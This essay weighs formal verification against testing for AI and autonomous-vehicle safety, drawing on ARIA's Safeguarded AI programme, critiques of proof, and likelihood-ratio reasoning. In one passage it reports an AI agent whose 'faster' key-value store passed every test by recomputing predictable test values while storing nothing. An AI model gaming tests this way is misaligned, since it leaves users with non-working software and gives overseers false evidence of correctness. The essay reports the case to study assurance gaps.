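Suppose a car's model takes ten steps a second, or 36,000 in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for an hour's driving is only 96.5 per cent. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent would need ε to be about 1 in 36 million. Engineers can't get that value of ε from the proof, so they would have to compare the model with real roads.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda, but acknowledges that suitable world models are still hard to build.

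Dalrymple directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that builds tools for such guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI because general models were improving quickly. The programme also widened its focus from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work.

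Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids. One reason he gives is that feedback comes faster in information technology. A firewall also suits proof better than a system that has to recognise pedestrians, because its designers can define exactly which messages it should let through.

### The objection that proofs are not about physical systems

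The philosopher James Fetzer made the classic objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of them. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm but not about a program in this sense, so verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". In the car, an overheated chip could stop the controller from braking without contradicting the theorem.

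The article drew angry replies. One letter, headed *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field, arguing that verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal methods, had himself written that mathematics can't settle whether a specification does anything useful. Fetzer's argument works against anyone who claims certainty, but evidence can be valuable without being certain, and tests don't provide certainty either.

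*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes a more practical version of the argument, using the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal flaws, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer had no defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis put software at about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent, which is well worth having but leaves most of the risk.

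Dickson expects the most serious AI threats to be even harder to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, for example, engineers would need a model of its effects on the human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

One commenter objected that Dalrymple and colleagues propose something narrower, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That objection is fair, and the narrower property is much easier to specify. But the proof would not cover a dangerous pathogen that nobody had listed.

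Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems to be verifiable. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up well, but another commenter raised a problem that better theorem provers don't solve. Engineers can specify that a program never overruns its memory. It is much harder to specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests, because they would have to describe all the ways it might harm other systems.

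Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that there are theoretical limits to specifying correct behaviour. One result is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This may matter less in practice, since engineers often solve NP-complete problems by avoiding the hardest cases. Designing for verification, as Omohundro advises, is one way to do that.

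Other critics accept proof as a tool but not as a complete solution. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to build verified software but does not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent account of what a proof leaves out. It distinguishes three gaps. The evaluation gap is the chance that a program breaks its stated requirements within the modelled environment and nobody notices. A sound proof closes this gap, but it does not close the requirement gap, between the stated requirements and what people want, or the model gap, between the modelled environment and the real one.

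In one of their examples, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test values were predictable, so the program recalculated them when asked. Nobody had thought to write down that the program must store what users give it. A proof based on the same requirements and test values could have succeeded too.

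Krentsel and colleagues recommend using evidence from deployment to keep correcting the requirements and the model. This is sensible, but it means learning from some failures in use, which is easier to accept for a database than for a car.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but a proof can't expose a mistake in anything its model leaves out, while a test on a real car can, even if nobody had considered that mistake.

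### Weighing evidence by the claim it supports

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give proof no special status. They treat formal verification and hazard analysis as specialist work that engineers do outside the assurance argument and then cite in it. The argument has to show how each result bears on a claim.

How much evidence should count depends on the claim it is used to support, as a wartime example shows. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aeroplanes. Damaged planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour, because planes hit there were not coming back. The bullet holes were good evidence of where a plane could be hit and survive, but armouring the areas with the most holes would have protected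 the wrong part.

In the thesis *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, Standish (2020) also favours a mixture of evidence. Standish studied how courts, medicine and government judge evidence, then built a tool for combining different kinds of software evidence and applied it to defence case studies. Standish concludes that diverse evidence can achieve the same level of compliance as following a full development process. This suggests that a single prescribed process is unnecessary, though equal compliance does not establish equal safety.

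The one real advantage of a fixed ranking is that it is harder to manipulate. Developers who can argue about the weight of each item will probably argue for giving more weight to the evidence they already have. One safeguard is to make them estimate, before they see a result, how likely it would be if the system were unsafe.

### Good's measure

The likelihood ratio uses that estimate. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, it is

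P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. An assessor multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. For example, evidence with a ratio of 10 raises odds of 4 to 1 (80 per cent) to 40 to 1 (97.6 per cent). A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Good's measure is the logarithm of the ratio. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War. It is convenient because the measures of independent pieces of evidence can be added. In base 10, ratios of 10 and 100 have measures of 1 and 2, which add up to 3, the measure of a ratio of 1,000.

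Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, discuss several such measures. They value Good's measure partly because it makes assessors consider the opposite of what they hope to show. They also point out that after many successful tests, another success is expected and adds little. A different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, may add more.

### What limits the weight of a proof

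Suppose engineers try to prove that the car's controller works. If the car is safe, they succeed in 95 per cent of cases. In the other 5 per cent, the tool or the engineers run out of time.

If the car is unsafe, the result depends on where the danger lies. If any of it lies inside the proof's model, assume that the attempt fails. If all of it lies outside, assume that the proof succeeds, because the model contains nothing wrong. Let *u* be the probability that, if the car is unsafe, all the danger lies outside the model. Then

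P(proof succeeds | unsafe) = *u* × 1 + (1 − *u*) × 0 = *u*,

and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/*u*. Even if the proof always succeeded on a safe car, the ratio could not exceed 1/*u*. A better prover can't raise this cap, because the cap depends on what the model leaves out.

The value of *u* depends on the claim. For the narrow claim that the controller brakes in time after a correct report, most of the danger comes from the program, so *u* might be 2 per cent. The ratio is then 0.95/0.02, or about 48. For the claim that the car is safe for pedestrians, most of the danger comes from the detector missing pedestrians. If *u* is 70 per cent, the ratio is 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4.

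Now suppose the engineers test the whole car and see no failures. A safe car always passes. An unsafe car passes 1 per cent of the time if the tests are representative, which is about the chance that a car failing in exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters would get through 4,602 of them. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the tests are unrepresentative and would pass any car. The probability that an unsafe car passes is therefore

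0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

which gives a ratio of 1/0.109, or about 9.

| Clean result | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure (base 10) | Confidence, starting from 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, with *u* at 2 per cent | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 1.68 | 99.5 per cent |
| Tests of the whole car | 1 | 0.109 | 9 | 0.96 | 97.3 per cent |
| Proof, with *u* at 70 per cent | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 84.4 per cent |

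These inputs are invented, but the comparison does not depend on their exact values. With this test campaign, the proof carries more weight than the tests only when *u* is below about 10 per cent. An assessor who can't estimate *u* precisely may still be able to tell whether it is below that.

The ratio for the tests is also limited to below 10, however many clean encounters the engineers add, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests are unrepresentative. Reducing that chance to 2 per cent would raise the ratio from 9 to about 34.

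The calculation assumes that the proof never succeeds when there is danger inside the model, which favours the proof. If a wrong formalization let it succeed in 1 per cent of such cases, the ratio of 48 would fall to 32, while the ratio of 1.4 would barely change.

Attempting a proof can be useful even when success would be only weak evidence of safety. With *u* at 70 per cent, the attempt would fail 30 per cent of the time if the car were unsafe and 5 per cent of the time if it were safe. Failure would therefore divide the odds of safety by six, while success would multiply them by only 1.4.

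An assessor can multiply the ratios for the proof and the tests only if the two kinds of evidence are independent, both when the car is safe and when it is unsafe. They would not be independent if the proof and the tests relied on the same mistake in the specification.

### Why the hazard log has no ratio of its own

The hazard log affects what "unsafe" means in each row of the table, so it shouldn't be added as a row of its own. Nobody can estimate how often an unsafe car would pass until they know what counts as unsafe.

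Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways for the car to be unsafe, of which 30 lie inside the proof's model and 70 outside. The proof's ratio is 1.4. If 69 of the 70 involve missed pedestrians and the engineers never thought of them, they would count only 31 ways, with just one outside the model. They would put *u* at about 3 per cent and calculate a ratio of about 29. The omissions from their hazard log would make the proof look about 20 times stronger.

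Engineers need the hazard log to judge how much weight a proof should carry, so it makes little sense to ask whether the proof outweighs the log.

Evidence about the hazard log itself does have a likelihood ratio. Suppose a second team searches for hazards and finds nothing new. If the log is complete, this result is certain. If the log is missing one hazard and the team has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, the chance of finding nothing new is 40 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a complete log over one missing that hazard is therefore 1/0.4, or 2.5.

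### When the order reverses

With these inputs, the tests count for more than the proof on pedestrian safety. Engineers could reduce *u* by adding a perception contract to the model, but any weight the proof gained would then depend on tests of the detector.

The order reverses for claims whose dangers a model can capture. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and boundaries on where a robot may go, are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. A proof that software enforces a speed limit can have a low *u*, although engineers still have to check that the speed sensor works.

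Proof also counts for more relative to testing when the tolerable failure rate is extremely low. Suppose a system counts as unsafe if it fails once in 10 million hours. A system that fails at that rate has a 99.9 per cent chance of completing 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, so a clean result has a ratio of only about 1.001. Even a proof with a ratio of 1.4 counts for more.

An adversary can have a similar effect. If there is a 90 per cent chance that attackers will find inputs unlike those in the tests, the ratio for the clean tests falls from 9 to about 1.1. A proof that covers every possible input still counts for as much under such attacks, provided they go through the part of the system it covers. This favours proof for a firewall, but proof would not help a pedestrian whom the car's detector had missed.
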